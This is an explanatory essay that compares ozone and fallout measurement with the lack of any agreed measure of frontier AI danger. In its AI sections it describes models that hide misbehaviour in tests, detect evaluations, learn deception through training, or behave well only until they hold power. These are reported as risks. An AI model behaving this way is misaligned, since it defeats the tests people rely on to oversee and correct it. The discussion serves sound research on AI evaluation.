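# Why AI danger has no agreed physical reading, as ozone loss and fallout did, and whether capability measurements could supply one

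## What does it mean to say that AI danger has no instrument reading?

In the second half of the twentieth century, scientists tied several invisible dangers to numbers that other people could check. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and staff at monitoring stations reported the amount of ozone overhead in Dobson units. One unit equals a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure, so a value of 300 means a layer 3 mm thick. Nuclear weapons tests released radioactive strontium-90, which the body takes up into bones and teeth as it does calcium. Laboratories reported how much strontium-90 they found in a litre of milk.

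Instruments measured ozone loss and fallout, but none measures how dangerous frontier models, the most capable general artificial intelligence (AI) models of the day, have become. People judge the danger from test results, trends and arguments, and well-informed people can reach opposite conclusions from the same material.

An indicator is a quantity people measure to learn about a danger they cannot observe directly. A reading is one value of an indicator, with its unit and uncertainty. The contrast between ozone and AI is easy to overstate, because no instrument measured the danger of ozone loss directly either. A Dobson reading gives the amount of ozone overhead, and a low one is alarming only to someone who already accepts that less ozone means more ultraviolet light at the ground, and that more ultraviolet light means more skin cancer. Saying that AI danger has no instrument reading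 therefore means both that nobody has settled on a quantity to measure and that nobody has established how a change in that quantity would lead to harm.

### The dangers and the evidence for them

The complaint mostly concerns two dangers. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop or correct them. At the extreme, AI systems would take power from humans altogether. Catastrophic misuse means that a person or group uses an AI model to do mass harm they could not otherwise have done, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on the computer systems a country depends on. Smaller harms, such as biased answers, raise a different measurement problem, since people can count many of them as they happen.

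Part of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask a model to find a flaw in software, or watch whether it tampers with its shutdown mechanism, and then score the result. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats these tests as experiments and asks, as a biologist would of a laboratory paper, what the researchers measured and what claims that measurement supports.

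Trends are results plotted over time, such as rising scores, longer tasks completed or more computing power used in training. Forecasters extend them into the future, and this step is the least reliable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months, because AI systems may start to improve AI research itself and nobody knows whether that would produce a sudden jump in their capabilities.

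The case that people could lose control of AI rests mostly on argument, because no such catastrophe has happened. Holden Karnofsky gives a short version in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes. He argues that developers train AI systems largely by trial and error, and that when they are mistaken about the right answer, they reward the wrong one and so may teach a system to deceive. A very capable system trained this way could have aims that nobody intended, and could deceive and overpower people in pursuit of them. No measurement now available settles whether any of these steps is correct.

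### Source, state, exposure and harm

Specialists in environmental health classify measurements by where they fall on the path from cause to injury. In *Environmental Health Indicators for Decision-making* (1997), the United Nations described a World Health Organization project that arranged indicators along a chain: the forces driving a problem, the pressures they put on the environment, the state of the environment, people's exposure, the effects on health, and the actions governments can take at each point. Four links are enough to compare ozone with AI. The source of ozone loss was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy ozone after they drift into the upper atmosphere.

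| Link | What an indicator tracks | Ozone example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The activity or substance that causes the harm | Tonnes of CFCs that factories produce |
| State | The condition of the threatened system | The ozone column, in Dobson units |
| Exposure | What reaches people | Ultraviolet light at ground level |
| Harm | The injury itself | Cases of skin cancer |

Measuring at any point in the chain has a drawback. Source figures are available early, but anyone who relies on them has to assume that every later link holds. Counts of harm are the most convincing but the least timely, since skin cancer takes many years to appear. Habits such as sunbathing also affect the totals. The boundaries between links are partly a matter of judgement. *Development of Environmental Health Indicators in Brazil and Other Countries* (Carneiro, Oliveira and colleagues, 2005) describes a Canadian scheme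 that classes the rate of ozone loss as an exposure indicator, alongside radiation doses, rather than as a state indicator.

Most existing AI measurements are indicators of the source. They describe the model, such as how much computation went into its training or how it scored on a test. An indicator of state would measure how well institutions and networks could withstand or reverse a dangerous action by an AI system. An indicator of exposure would measure which systems have access to what, and with how much supervision. Neither state nor exposure has a widely accepted measure. For harm, a catastrophe would not provide a useful series of counts to learn from.

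### Six tests of a shared indicator

Plenty of numbers bear on a danger without being able to settle an argument between people who distrust one another. An indicator that can do so should pass most of these tests:

1. It has a known causal link to the harm. Scientists can explain how a change in the indicator leads to injury, and they have evidence for the steps in between.
2. It has a stable unit, with calibration, so that a value from this year means the same as one from twenty years ago or from another country.
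3. Independent or hostile parties can repeat the measurement. A rival government can use its own staff and equipment and arrive at the same value, within the stated uncertainty.
4. The thing measured does not react to being measured. The ozone layer does not thicken when somebody points an instrument at it.
5. A baseline or threshold gives the number meaning. A lone value tells nobody whether to worry.
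6. Laypeople can understand it well enough to see that a change is bad news.

Four of the six tests closely resemble criteria that Hambling, Weinstein and Slaney (2011) list in *A Review of Frameworks for Developing Environmental Health Indicators*. Their seventeen criteria, for indicators of climate and health, include a known link between the two, consistency over time and place, past data that provide a baseline, and a form that users can understand. They add that few indicators can meet every criterion, so failing one test counts against a number but doesn't disqualify it.

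The tests on hostile parties and on reaction have no clear counterpart in that list, presumably because health agencies seldom need them. Emissions testing shows what can go wrong without them. Karnofsky recalls that Volkswagen programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and that the cars gave off up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides on the road. The problem is worse with AI because the model itself may detect the test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises AI oversight for relying on benchmarks that miss how models "perform for the test".

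### Calibration and construct validity

Calibration means checking an instrument against a known standard so that its readings mean the same everywhere. The international vocabulary of measurement terms, maintained by a joint committee of measurement and standards bodies (JCGM, 2012), divides calibration into two steps. A laboratory that counts radioactive decays first puts a sample with a known strontium-90 content into its counter and records the count. It then uses that relation in reverse to convert the count from a milk sample with unknown content into a quantity of strontium-90. If the laboratory's standard was itself checked against a better one, the uncertainty grows with each step away from the original reference.

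The same vocabulary accepts measurements that have no physical unit such as the metre. Engineers express the hardness of metals on the Rockwell scale, for example, where the number refers to a specified procedure. A test score for an AI model could in principle work this way, but the procedure would have to stay fixed and different laboratories would have to get the same result from it. JCGM calls such agreement between laboratories "reproducibility", and reserves "repeatability" for repeat measurements by the same people with the same equipment in the same place. The third test above requires reproducibility, which is the more demanding of the two.

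Forecasters use "calibration" in another sense. They call a person's confidence well calibrated if the things that person calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) identifies producing calibrated confidence statements as the most underdeveloped part of AI governance, and argues that an organisation that is overconfident in its evidence will meet failures it did not expect. The two senses are independent, so a laboratory's director can be overconfident even if its counter is perfectly calibrated.

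Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the thing it is said to measure (the "construct"), such as safety or reasoning. Chemists agree on what ozone is, so measuring it raises few questions about construct validity, but for AI those questions are central. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a test can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover. For example, a safety test made up entirely of requests for insults might produce very stable scores and reveal nothing about sabotage.

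Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for this problem across 56 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was designed to measure, tested 53 models on them, and compared the rankings. Two good tests of the same thing should put the models in roughly the same order, but safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because rankings on reasoning tests often matched rankings on tests of other abilities about as well as they matched each other. Accuracy rankings on BBQ, a widely used bias test, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test whose results developers publish with a new commercial model.

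These findings do not prove that the benchmarks are bad, because, as Desai and colleagues point out, weak agreement may mean that a concept such as bias has several legitimate parts. That explanation would still make a single reading hard to obtain. HELM Safety, a test suite, averages five benchmarks into one score, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that readers commonly take this average as a measurement of how safe a model is. Yet when Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models, they needed three separate factors to account for most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. An average of the three would hide which one had changed, and none of them is a tendency to escape human control.

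Part of the difficulty is what metrologists call definitional uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete description of the thing to be measured. JCGM treats it as a minimum that no improvement in the instrument can lower. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed AI safety benchmarks and found that only 38% grounded their definitions in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. If the people who build the tests have not agreed on what safety is, better tests alone will not remove this uncertainty.

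### Who has complained, and about what

In *Flying blind into the AI age* (September 2026), Maike Osborne and Fazl Barez argued that better tools are urgently needed to measure the safety of advanced AI. In a separate statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, Osborne, a professor at Oxford, argues that the ability to measure AI systems is falling behind the ability to build them. According to Osborne, capable observers disagree about what current models can do and where they are heading, and the evidence rarely settles these disagreements because it is "thin and poorly calibrated". Osborne objects in particular to single scores from fixed benchmarks that are reported without their uncertainty or any indication of when they stop being valid. On this view, a useful claim about an AI system has an expiry date, because developers keep updating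 the system.

Cotra's more basic complaint is that there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and no shared understanding of how large that risk is now. Companies publish results on benchmarks of good behaviour, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She therefore gives producing much more public evidence priority over any scheme to verify companies' safety claims.

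Karnofsky's earlier essay explains why the gap might be hard to close even with plenty of effort. He gives four reasons, each with a nickname:

- The Lance Armstrong problem: a model that behaves well in tests may be safe, or may be good at hiding what it does, as the cyclist was with his doping.
- The King Lear problem: good behaviour while humans hold power may not carry over to a time when AI systems hold it. Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave up the throne.
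- The lab mice problem: systems less able than humans may not show the behaviour that researchers most need to study.
- The first contact problem: nobody has experience of anything far more capable than humans, so success with lesser systems may not carry over.

The third reason is weaker now than when Karnofsky wrote that the AI systems of the day were not advanced enough to deceive and manipulate in the ways researchers wanted to study. Researchers now have more to observe. In September 2026 Cotra referred to a recent wave of incidents in which models had acted against their developers' intentions, and to two leading companies that had slowed part of their training in response. The second reason has changed little, because nobody can responsibly give an AI system a real chance to take over and see what it does, whereas regulators can drive a Volkswagen on an ordinary road and measure its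 exhaust.

A single reading of AI danger may be too much to ask for, since societies manage many risks tolerably well without one. The danger of cars has no single measure, but manufacturers crash test vehicles, drivers try them out where little can go wrong, and companies recall a model when a fault turns up. *Getting the Measure of AI* (2026), from the UK's national metrology institute, NPL, credits measurement with laying the foundations of safe aviation and pharmaceuticals, but that took many separate measurements and standards, which no one number sums up. AI might likewise need many modest instruments more than a single unit like the Dobson unit for ozone.

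Karnofsky wishes AI safety were like car safety, and his reasons for doubting that it is show where this objection applies. The car method works because a test crash is a fair guide to a real one, and because the worst outcome is usually a handful of accidents followed by a recall. Some AI problems meet these conditions, such as offensive language, which he says is fairly easy to test for. Both conditions are disputed for loss of control. The car method also assumes a regulator who can order the recall. Governments that compete over AI have no common regulator, so a number that each could check for itself would be more useful to them than to a car inspector.

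## How was ozone loss measured, and what did the readings settle?

British observers began measuring ozone at Halley, a research station on the Antarctic coast, in the 1950s to improve weather forecasts and test theories of how the atmosphere circulates. Nobody then feared for the ozone layer. In 1985 their record revealed a large and unexpected loss, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. The link between the measurement and the treaty was less direct than these dates suggest. Several research groups came close to missing the loss, scientists still disagreed about its cause when governments signed, and the treaty regulates chemical production rather than the thickness of the ozone layer.

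### How a Dobson spectrophotometer works

The Halley observers used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which the British physicist Gordon Dobson first built in 1927. It compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs the shorter one strongly and the longer one weakly, so a thicker ozone layer makes the shorter wavelength much dimmer relative to the longer one.

Prisms inside the instrument spread the light out, and narrow slits let through only the two chosen wavelengths, which fall in turn on a light detector. The operator turns a dial that dims the stronger beam until both beams give the same signal. The position of the dial then gives the ratio of their intensities. Leaving aside the light that air and dust scatter, ozone affects the ratio as follows:

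log₁₀(R₀ / R) = a × m × X

R is the intensity of the strongly absorbed wavelength divided by that of the weakly absorbed one, measured on the ground, and R₀ is the same ratio above the atmosphere. The difference in how strongly ozone absorbs the two wavelengths is a, the length of the sunlight's slanting path through the ozone layer divided by that of a vertical path is m, and the thickness of the ozone in centimetres is X.

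One common pair of wavelengths is about 305 and 325 nanometres, for which a is roughly 1.8 per centimetre. When the sun is low enough for m to equal 2, 300 Dobson units of ozone (X = 0.3) make the right-hand side 1.08, so R is about 12 times smaller than R₀. At 200 units, R is only about 5 times smaller. Losing a third of the ozone therefore more than doubles the ratio measured on the ground, a change far larger than the errors of a well-maintained instrument.

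R₀ is the reading the instrument would give above the atmosphere, and observers estimate it from the ground. They take readings through the day as the sun's height changes, plot them against the length of the light's path through the air, and extend the line back to a path of zero. This procedure, called a Langley plot, works only if the ozone stays steady while the sun moves. Mistakes here can distort years of data. *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (1977) reported that the R₀ values adopted for different instruments had been inconsistent, and gave a recalculated series for the Survey, the UK's polar research institute.

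Observers also measure a second pair of wavelengths and subtract one result from the other. Dirt or ageing parts tend to shift all the wavelengths together, so subtracting cancels most of the error, as Jonathan Shanklin, who processed the Halley data, explained in an interview with Norton (*Jon Shanklin*, 1999).

### The fall at Halley

Shanklin joined the Survey in 1977 and found a backlog of handwritten observations. When the Survey planned an open day, he decided to compare recent ozone values with older ones. According to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by UKRI, the UK's public research funder, he hoped to show that spray cans and the supersonic airliner Concorde were doing no harm. The recent values for October, which is spring in Antarctica, were lower than the older ones.

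Joseph Farman, who led the work, was not persuaded. Antarctic ozone rises when the stratosphere warms in spring, and the date of that warming varies, so a low October reading might only mean that the warming was late. Earlier work by the Survey had suggested looking for a trend in late summer and autumn, when ozone varies least. Shanklin kept working through the backlog until he could show that October ozone was falling from year to year. His internal paper of November 1984 finally convinced Farman and their colleague Brian Gardiner.

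October ozone values had started at around 300 Dobson units in the late 1950s and fell below 200 for the first time in 1983. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported the decline in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, published in Nature in May 1985. They pointed out that earlier assessments relied on simplified models of the atmosphere at 30° north, whose results scientists often treated as global estimates. They had found no sign of a change in the winds of the lower stratosphere, so they looked for a chemical cause and proposed that extreme cold made the Antarctic air unusually sensitive to chlorine. A graph in the paper showed ozone falling as CFCs accumulated. They had inverted the CFC axis and scaled it so that the two sets of points matched, which made the link easy to see but did not prove it.

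The Survey had sent a new Dobson, number 123, to replace number 31, and a careless replacement could have made ozone appear to fall when the atmosphere had not changed. In the southern summer of 1981–82, Shanklin ran the two instruments side by side at Halley for about two weeks. The new one stood outside on the snow at about −12°C, well below the temperatures at which its makers had calibrated it, so he had to work out a new temperature correction before he could rely on its results. Once corrected, its readings agreed with those of the old instrument.

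Shanklin described other checks to Norton. Monthly tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal drift. In trials at the station, pointing the instrument slightly wrong changed the result by only a few units. The decline continued even though the observers changed every two years. The seasonal pattern was further evidence against a fault, since the instrument would have had to fail every October and recover by March.

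The Survey did not regularly compare its Halley instruments with the world standard, because shipping an instrument out and back would have interrupted the record for about two years and might have shaken the optics out of adjustment. Shanklin thought his calibrations might be accurate only to about 10%, which was too imprecise to detect a change of 1% but good enough to detect a loss of a third.

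Readings from 1958 show why the checks mattered. Observers at the French station Dumont d'Urville used photographic plates and reported spring values of 110–120 units, as low as those in a modern ozone hole. Some people have cited these values as evidence that the hole existed before CFCs could have caused it. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, responds that the more extensive Dobson measurements show no ozone hole at that time.

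### How other groups nearly missed it

Halley was one station, and groups with far greater resources were also monitoring ozone over Antarctica. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) describes how several reasonable decisions at NASA, the US space agency, combined to hide the loss. Bhartia and McPeters helped to process the agency's satellite data.

Scientists expected CFCs to destroy ozone mainly at a height of about 40 km, where there is little of it, and to reduce total ozone by only about 1% a decade. Natural variation is much larger than that, and few instruments hold their calibration well enough to detect such a small change. Nobody therefore expected to detect a loss in total ozone for at least ten years, and Antarctica was not an obvious place to look.

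NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in October 1978, carried two instruments that measured ozone from the ultraviolet light the atmosphere scatters back to space. Contamination dulled their optics within a year, and a scientific panel judged the instruments unfit to track the small ozone changes that models predicted. Engineers found a remedy in about 1983. At that time, data processing ran about nine months late because computers were slow and staff had to move data by hand.

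Satellite measurements of scattered light are not enough on their own to calculate the amount of ozone, so NASA's software started from 21 typical profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. The software marked values far outside that range as unreliable, including a great many over Antarctica when NASA processed the results for the spring of 1983.

The team ruled out a fault in the ageing satellite and turned to ground measurements. The international data centre in Canada had published readings from a Dobson at the South Pole, a station that NASA had long trusted. The readings showed normal values of about 300 units, roughly twice what the satellite data implied. The South Pole readings were wrong. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, explains that the observers had read the wrong channels on the instrument, and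 that the station's scientists withdrew the figures in 1986. The Halley readings would have supported the satellite data, but the Survey had not sent them to the data centre.

In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre to report values of around 200 units and ask whether satellites could confirm them. Wallops launched balloons and rockets, while a different centre, Goddard, handled the satellite data. A manager passed the letter to a colleague, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone contacted Goddard. Contacting Goddard would not have helped at once, because it had not yet processed that season's data. The new finding was the decline from year to year, which only a long record could reveal. A value of 200 units was not startling in itself, since satellites had occasionally recorded values that low over Antarctica since 1970.

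The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi also measured unusually low ozone, at Syowa station in 1982. He presented the result at a conference in Greece in 1984, where it attracted little notice. Martin Heimann recalls, in a comment under Schmidt's article, that people there told Chubachi to check the instrument's calibration. The advice was sensible given the evidence they had, because Syowa's record was patchy and Chubachi could show only one unusual season, not a trend.

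### Did NASA's software discard the hole?

NASA's software flagged the low ozone values without deleting them, and the agency's staff noticed the flags. The South Pole station sent its October 1984 readings directly to NASA, and these agreed with the satellite data. In December 1984, five months before the British paper on the Halley readings appeared, the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague. In the popular version of the story, NASA's computers threw away the low values, and nobody at the agency knew until staff rechecked the data after the British paper. Schmidt, a climate scientist who admits to having told it that way, found this version mostly true but wrong on an important point.

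The accounts differ on dates and thresholds. Bhartia and McPeters date the processing of the crucial data to June 1984 and give 200 units as the bottom of the standard range. Schmidt says the work started in August and that values under 180 were flagged. Norton, who interviewed Shanklin in 1999, understood that NASA had identified the problem in July. Whichever date is right, the December summary shows that NASA had found the loss independently.

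Farman remained scornful. In an oral history that a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article, he claims that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. Bhartia and McPeters reply, in effect, that the team found the anomaly within hours of processing the data and analysed it within days. Both accounts can be partly right, since the team could act quickly once it had processed a season's data and still be many months behind events. Schmidt blames poor communication between groups more than faith in software, which fits the evidence better than the popular story. NASA's main check failed because of a human error at the South Pole, and the station that could have corrected the error was outside the shared archive.

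In Prague in August 1985, the NASA team showed a satellite map of ozone loss across the whole continent, which the readings from Halley could not show. The chemist Sherwood Rowland passed an image to the New York Times, which printed it that November. The "hole" is a region where ozone is thin but not absent. Scientists now draw its edge at 220 Dobson units (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*).

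### From theory to treaty

Concern about CFCs had begun with chemistry. In 1974 Mario Molina and Rowland argued that CFCs, which hardly react with anything near the ground, would survive until ultraviolet light in the stratosphere broke them apart and freed their chlorine. Chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reactions leave the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Governments began to act on this prediction from laboratory chemistry before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

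| Date | Event | Evidence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory | No measured loss |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays | No measured loss |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, a promise to cooperate on ozone without binding cuts | Models predict small, slow losses |
| May 1985 | The Halley paper appears | Large spring loss over one station |
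| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | Loss across Antarctica, cause in dispute |
| Autumn 1987 | Scientists report the results of the aircraft campaign | Chlorine tied to the Antarctic loss |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports | Smaller losses over populated northern regions |
| 1990 | Governments agree to phase out CFCs completely | Cause broadly settled |

The Halley and satellite readings showed that Antarctic ozone was falling sharply each spring, but not why. Some scientists thought ozone-poor air was welling up from below, and others suspected the solar cycle. Bowman (1986) concluded from the satellite data that changes in circulation had contributed to the decline. The 1974 theory did not explain the hole, because it predicted the main effect much higher up and in no particular season. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues (1986) proposed the missing step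 in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*. Clouds form in the stratosphere during the Antarctic winter, and reactions on their particles turn chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that attack ozone when sunlight returns.

To choose between the explanations, scientists had to measure other gases besides ozone. In August and September 1987, NASA and its partners flew research aircraft from southern Chile into the cold air over Antarctica. If upwelling were responsible, that air should have carried gases from lower levels and little active chlorine. The instruments found high concentrations of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the cycle above. In late August the chlorine was already present, but much of the ozone remained. By mid-September, ozone dropped steeply wherever chlorine monoxide rose, almost as a mirror image. One of the flights that showed this most clearly took place on 16 September,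 the day the Protocol opened for signature in Montreal, so the negotiators could not have used its results.

The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists that NASA organised, then asked whether ozone was also falling where most people live. Its members reviewed the ground station records, corrected calibration errors and removed the effects of known natural cycles. They also used the Dobson network to correct the satellite record, because an ageing part on Nimbus-7 had made the global decline look larger than it was. They found that ozone between 30° and 64° north had fallen by 1.7–3% from 1969 to 1986, with larger losses in winter. Within weeks of the panel's report, the chemical company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

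### Did the hole influence the Protocol?

People who credit the discovery of the ozone hole with bringing about the treaty can point to the timing. UKRI states that the Halley research "led directly" to the Protocol, and cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the agreement would have come five to ten years later without the discovery. Shanklin says the case was easy to explain to politicians, who could see a picture of the hole and knew that ultraviolet light causes skin cancer.

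Bhartia and McPeters doubt there was a direct effect, since plans to phase out the chemicals were already under way. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, similarly says in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments acted on a theory about future harm, without firm evidence of damage, and that the unexplained loss over Antarctica was not part of the case for controls. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives more weight to a large international scientific assessment published in 1986, which gave the delegations a common account of what continued growth in CFCs would do.

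Karen Litfin objected in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the negotiators still had the ozone hole in mind, even though the formal argument left it out. They all knew that something drastic had happened that no model had predicted. In her view, this made it harder to recommend waiting for better evidence, even though nobody could yet say that CFCs were to blame.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as influence. Benedick's testimony is good evidence of the arguments delegates used, but weaker evidence of what made them receptive. The Deloitte estimate is the least convincing part of the case for a strong effect, because it depends on the assumption that the hole would otherwise have stayed hidden for years. NASA had already submitted its own summary by December 1984, and Schmidt judges that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would soon have reported the loss, with a similar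 effect on the talks. The hole probably made a strong agreement easier to reach. Its influence on the tightening of the treaty after 1987 is much clearer, since scientists had by then traced the hole to chlorine. Governments accepted binding limits before anyone had established what the alarming readings meant, so ozone is a poor example of a measurement that produced a treaty by ending an argument.

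### What the treaty controls

The Protocol limits how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce and consume, and sets no target for the thickness of the ozone layer. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The original text froze CFCs at their 1986 level and then required them to be halved by the end of the century. Governments weighted each chemical by its power to destroy ozone relative to CFC-11, so that a country could cut whichever CFCs it found easiest to replace.

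Dobson readings measure the ozone in the atmosphere, while the treaty acts on the source of the harm by limiting production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The ozone over any country depends on what every country has emitted, so a low reading doesn't show which country is responsible. CFCs stay in the air for 50 years or more, so a government could obey the rules for decades before the ozone recovered. Weather also changes the readings from year to year. Production was easier to regulate because it took place in a modest number of factories whose owners kept records, and a government could order them to stop.

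Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Policy*, cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for their claim that shared technical metrics have helped states cooperate. Most of them work for a company that is developing particles to cool the planet, and they want governments to adopt such a metric for that technology. The example supports their claim only if the metric is tonnes of chemicals, because governments never had to agree on how many Dobson units of ozone a tonne of CFCs would destroy.

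This choice made the obligations clear, but the treaty then depended on what governments reported about their own factories. Checking those reports required a separate kind of measurement.

### The illicit CFC-11

CFC-11 was once a common ingredient of insulating foam. The Protocol required countries to stop almost all production by 2010, and the production they reported was already close to zero. CFC-11 would keep leaking from old foam and refrigerators, but more slowly as these wore out.

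Monitoring stations far from industry measure the concentration of CFC-11 in the air. Emissions add to the total each year, while sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about a fiftieth of it. Scientists can therefore calculate emissions from the concentration and the rate of destruction, without relying on government reports. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes a year, roughly a quarter. They argued that leaks from old products could not easily account for the increase, which meant that someone was probably making the chemical again.

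A global average does not show where emissions come from. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined wind models with spikes in CFC-11 recorded at stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of the Chinese mainland. They traced an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained around half of the global rise. Too few stations lay near other industrial regions to locate the rest. Identifying the users required investigators on the ground. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted to using CFC-11.

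The Chinese government took action. According to Axios' *UN report* (2023), emissions had declined significantly since 2018 and the recovery of the ozone layer was back on course. The air measurements worked because foreign scientists could make them without entering China, and because almost any new production broke the rules. But about six years passed between the change in emissions and its publication. The Dobson network played no part in catching the offenders, because the extra CFC-11 would have taken much longer to affect ozone visibly, if it ever did.

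The treaty also has a legal gap, because it exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that manufacturers use up as raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that governments allowed this because they assumed only 0.5% of the material would escape. The researchers projected 3.6% for the rest of the century if nothing changes, as the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* reports. That could delay the recovery of ozone outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, even if every country complied fully.

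### The ozone layer in 2026

The hole kept deepening after the treaty because CFCs already in the air kept destroying ozone. Jones and Shanklin (1995), in *Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985*, found that Halley's spring values were still falling ten years after the original paper. In early October 2000 they reached about 110 units, which the British Antarctic Survey's *BAS Ozone Bulletin 04/00* put at 65% below normal. The concentration of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica peaked around that time and has since declined by about a third relative to its level before the hole, according to the United Nations' World Meteorological Organization in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

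A single year's reading is weak evidence about recovery, as the past two seasons show. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging about 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, and ozone over the South Pole dropped to 105 units on 17 October. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to the weather. An unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica kept a large mass of air cold enough for the destructive clouds to form. If the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000, the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger.

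Scientists therefore judge recovery from decades of ozone readings, measurements of the chemicals and models of the weather. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if governments keep to current policies. Confirming those dates will take sustained observation, but the monitoring network is shrinking, according to a WMO warning reported in Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Halley nearly lost its ozone programme in the early 1980s, when the Survey was looking for savings and the readings did not seem to be changing.

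## What did fallout counts measure, and who could check them?

Outsiders could detect radioactivity far more easily than ozone loss. In the 1950s uranium prospectors bought Geiger counters by mail order, and anyone who owned one could find heavy fallout. But only a chemical laboratory could measure strontium-90 in food. Laboratories that did not trust one another came to agree fairly well on how much of it was in milk and bone, but scientists never agreed on whether that amount would hurt anyone.

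### What a Geiger counter registers

A Geiger counter contains a sealed tube of gas with a thin wire along its centre, held at a high voltage. When radiation from a decaying atom enters the tube, it knocks electrons off some of the gas atoms. The voltage pulls these electrons towards the wire so fast that they knock loose many more, and the resulting pulse of current makes a click.

A Geiger counter's pulses are all about the same size, so they show the rate of ionising events but not which isotope (variety of an element) caused them. The counter misses most gamma rays, which pass through the gas without effect, and weak particles, which the tube wall stops. It also detects cosmic rays and radiation from ordinary rocks.

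Strontium-90 emits only beta particles, which are fast electrons that rarely escape from the body or from a bottle of milk. Any that do escape are hard to distinguish from the radiation of the milk's natural potassium, which is slightly radioactive. A litre of milk contains about 1.5 grams of potassium, which produces about 45 decays a second. At the average American level in the summer of 1958, the strontium-90 in the same litre produced about one decay every three seconds.

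Chemists had to break milk down to measure the strontium in it. Consumer Reports' *The milk all of us drink* (1959) describes how technicians boiled away the water, burned off the organic matter in an electric furnace and dissolved the ash. They then made the calcium and strontium settle out as solids, filtered these out and measured their radiation. Some laboratories also added a known amount of another isotope, strontium-85, to find out how much strontium they lost during the process.

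Fresh fallout also contains strontium-89, which behaves the same as strontium-90 in chemical reactions. Laboratories could tell the two apart because strontium-90 decays into radioactive yttrium-90, while strontium-89 decays into stable yttrium. Chemists let the purified strontium stand for about two weeks, extracted the yttrium that had formed and counted its decays.

### The strontium unit

One strontium unit is one picocurie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. In a picocurie, about 2.2 atoms decay each minute. In a 1953 report, RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military, called the same quantity a "sunshine unit". Plants, cows and people take up strontium along with calcium, so dividing by calcium let researchers compare grass, milk, bone and teeth on one scale.

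Consumer Reports tested milk from 50 cities for strontium-90 in the summer of 1958. New Orleans had the highest reading, at 15.6 units, or about 34 decays a minute for each gram of calcium in the milk (15.6 × 2.2). A litre of milk contains about 1.2 grams of calcium, so a litre of New Orleans milk had roughly 41 strontium-90 decays a minute.

Converting this to a dose requires further assumptions. Consumer Reports estimated that one strontium unit in bone delivers about a fifth of a rad (a unit of the radiation energy that tissue absorbs) over 70 years. If a child's bones had the same ratio of strontium-90 to calcium as New Orleans milk, they would receive about 3 rads in a lifetime, roughly as much as bones receive from natural radium. Children's bones actually had a lower ratio than the milk they drank.

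### The ash on the Lucky Dragon

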